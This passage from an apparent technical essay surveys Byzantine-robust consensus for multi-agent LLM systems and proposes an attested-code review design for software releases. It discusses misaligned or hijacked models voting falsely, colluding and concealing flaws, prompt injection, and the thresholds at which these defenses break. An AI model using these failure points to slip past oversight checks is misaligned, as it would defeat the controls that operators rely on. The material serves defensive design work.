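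Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested newer models from the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families without an adversary. In one task, six agents each held a fact about next week's staffing needs. Two of the facts described the same contract in different units, and a third cancelled a contract that a fourth had added. The agents exchanged estimates and explanations for ten rounds, and the median of their final estimates was the decision. Over 240 runs, the median was accurate to within one worker per role in 68.3%, but the agents' own estimates were within one worker of each other in only 41.7%. In 72 runs, the median was accurate even though the agents still disagreed. The experiment shows that a simple rule can produce a good decision from agents that have not converged. It does not show that the agents were unable to agree, because Gao never asked them to.

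When the agents exchanged only numbers, without explanations, the median was accurate in two of 240 runs. A group should therefore not cut off conversation between its models to protect itself from malicious text, at least for tasks where each member knows something the others don't. It can let the models talk and still make the decision in code.

### Filtering written answers

Code can sort numbers, but it needs some measure of quality to rank written answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* uses each agent's own model to score its peers' answers. The agent then discards up to f of the answers that scored lower than its own and revises its answer using the rest.

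In one test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three Byzantine agents discussed problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. With the filter, the honest agents' majority answer was right on 93.3% of problems after six rounds. Under an earlier method that relied on each agent's self-reported confidence, the figure was 10%, because the Byzantine agents claimed full confidence. The filter limited the harm from the Byzantine agents, but the honest agents had been right on every problem before the discussion and would have done better without it. Weaker agents can gain from discussion. In a test with small open models, the weaker ones improved from 43% to 60% on one set of mathematics problems.

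The model does the scoring, so the filter is only as reliable as the model's judgement. The paper acknowledges that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one.

DecentLLMs, the system in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, uses code for more of the work. Worker agents write answers, and separate evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria. A program then combines the scores for each answer using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. An extreme score shifts this point no more than a moderate one in the same direction, so a few dishonest evaluators cannot move it far. The system selects the answer with the best combined score.

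On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times. Two schemes that vote on a leader's proposal scored 64 and 50. The comparison is rough because the researchers simulated these two schemes by assuming the leader always proposed an answer of a certain middling rank.

They also took one question with eight honest evaluators and added Byzantine ones, which gave full marks to an answer the researchers had corrupted and zero to the others. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators. With seven, the corrupted answer won, although honest evaluators were still in the majority. Part of the difficulty was that the honest evaluators disagreed, scoring one correct answer anywhere from 19 to 100 out of 100. A robust median keeps the result close to the honest scores, but that guarantees little when those scores vary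 this much.

### One design, part by part

In these experiments, groups did better when ordinary code took over a step the model had been performing. This suggests a design in which the agreement rule, the counter and the permission checks run as attested code, and the model only supplies proposals.

In the earlier example, three agents review changes to a company's payment software, and a change can go live if two of them judge it "safe". Each agent runs an attested program, called the wrapper here. The model can run outside the enclave, even behind another company's API.

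1. The wrapper computes a hash of the proposed change and passes the change to the model.
2. The model returns a verdict and an explanation. The wrapper accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" as a verdict and enters it in a form with the hash and the member's name.
3. A trusted counter in the wrapper signs at most one form for each change, and the wrapper sends this form to the other members.
4. When the wrapper has "safe" forms from two members for the same hash, it prepares a release order.
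5. A permission check confirms that the order names the approved hash and a permitted system, and that the day's quota has not run out. The wrapper then signs the order.
6. The company's release server installs a change only if it has a valid order for it.

| Part | What is attested | Faults assumed | What is secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, prompt and memory | Nothing | Byzantine: false verdicts, collusion, silence | Nothing, since the output is only a proposal |
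| Form and counter | The wrapper's measurement and signing key | Crash only | A member gives all its peers the same verdict on a change |
| Vote count | The wrapper's measurement, including the number of votes required | Crash only | No single model can release a change |
| Permission check | The wrapper's measurement, including the list of permitted actions | Crash only | Only the reviewed change goes live, and only on a permitted system |
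| Release server | Its program, unless the company runs the server and trusts it | Crash only | No change goes live by another route |
| Host and network | Nothing | Byzantine: can stop or delay the wrapper and replace the model's verdict | Nothing, so a member may fall silent or vote falsely |

The counter needs the protections against copying and rewinding described earlier. Timers and network handling can stay outside the wrapper, as in SplitBFT, because a host that wants to stop the member can do so anyway. A guardrail that uses a second model to classify text does not belong in the trusted part, even if it is attested, because it can misclassify text. The trusted part would still be larger than a counter, and probably closer in size to one of SplitBFT's enclaves.

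The company can also guard against a faulty wrapper by having the release server require orders from two members. A compromised wrapper could then forge its own member's vote and order, but a correct wrapper would sign the other order only after finding two "safe" forms. The compromised wrapper would therefore do no more damage than one model that votes falsely.

This group tolerates one false vote (f = 1), whatever the cause. If A's host replaces the verdict of A's model and B's model is misaligned, the group has two false votes and a flawed change can go live. Running A's model inside the enclave and attesting its weights would help protect the verdict from the host, but the group does not rely on these measures to make the model honest.

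NxBFT left each operator's application outside its enclaves and had to assume that the application was honest. The vote also replaces that assumption.

### A program that cannot judge the content

The wrapper, like a counter, cannot check whether a verdict is true, so the change still goes live if two models miss or conceal the same flaw.

The wrapper can still limit which proposals take effect. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes this arrangement for tool use. The model proposes an action from a fixed list, ordinary code decides whether to allow it, and an adapter carries it out. If the deciding code is correct and every privileged action has to pass through it, no output from the model can cause an action that the rules forbid. Persuasive text can't sway the decision, because no model takes part in it. The paper calls this "an authorization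 guarantee, not a behavioral guarantee".

The value of the guarantee depends on how much harm the permitted actions can do. If an agent may pay only listed suppliers, at most $500 at a time and ten times a day, it can lose no more than $5,000 a day, whether it is misaligned, hijacked or mistaken. Testing the model cannot provide such a limit. But the rule also stops an honest agent from paying a $600 invoice, so tighter limits make the agent less useful.

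*Trustworthy Agentic AI* leaves the choice of rules to the designer, and some rules can be very strict. In *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026), an operator registers the hash of a document before the agent reads any outside input. If the agent later asks the hardware key to sign a different document, the program refuses within a millisecond, without calling a model, so a prompt injection cannot change what the key signs. But this works only if somebody has settled the document's content in advance, which leaves the agent little to decide.

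A check can also require evidence that does not come from the model. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes evaluating each action against a fixed policy using signed facts. If a fact has to be computed, the agent runs approved code and proves that this code produced the result, for instance by enclave attestation. Because the policy is deterministic, an outsider can later recompute the decision from the log. The review group could use this to require proof that the company's test suite ran on the exact change under review and passed. Two false "safe" verdicts would then not be enough to release a change that fails a known test. They could still release a change with a flaw that no test covers. The group's only protection against such flaws is its models' judgement and whatever independence there is between their errors.
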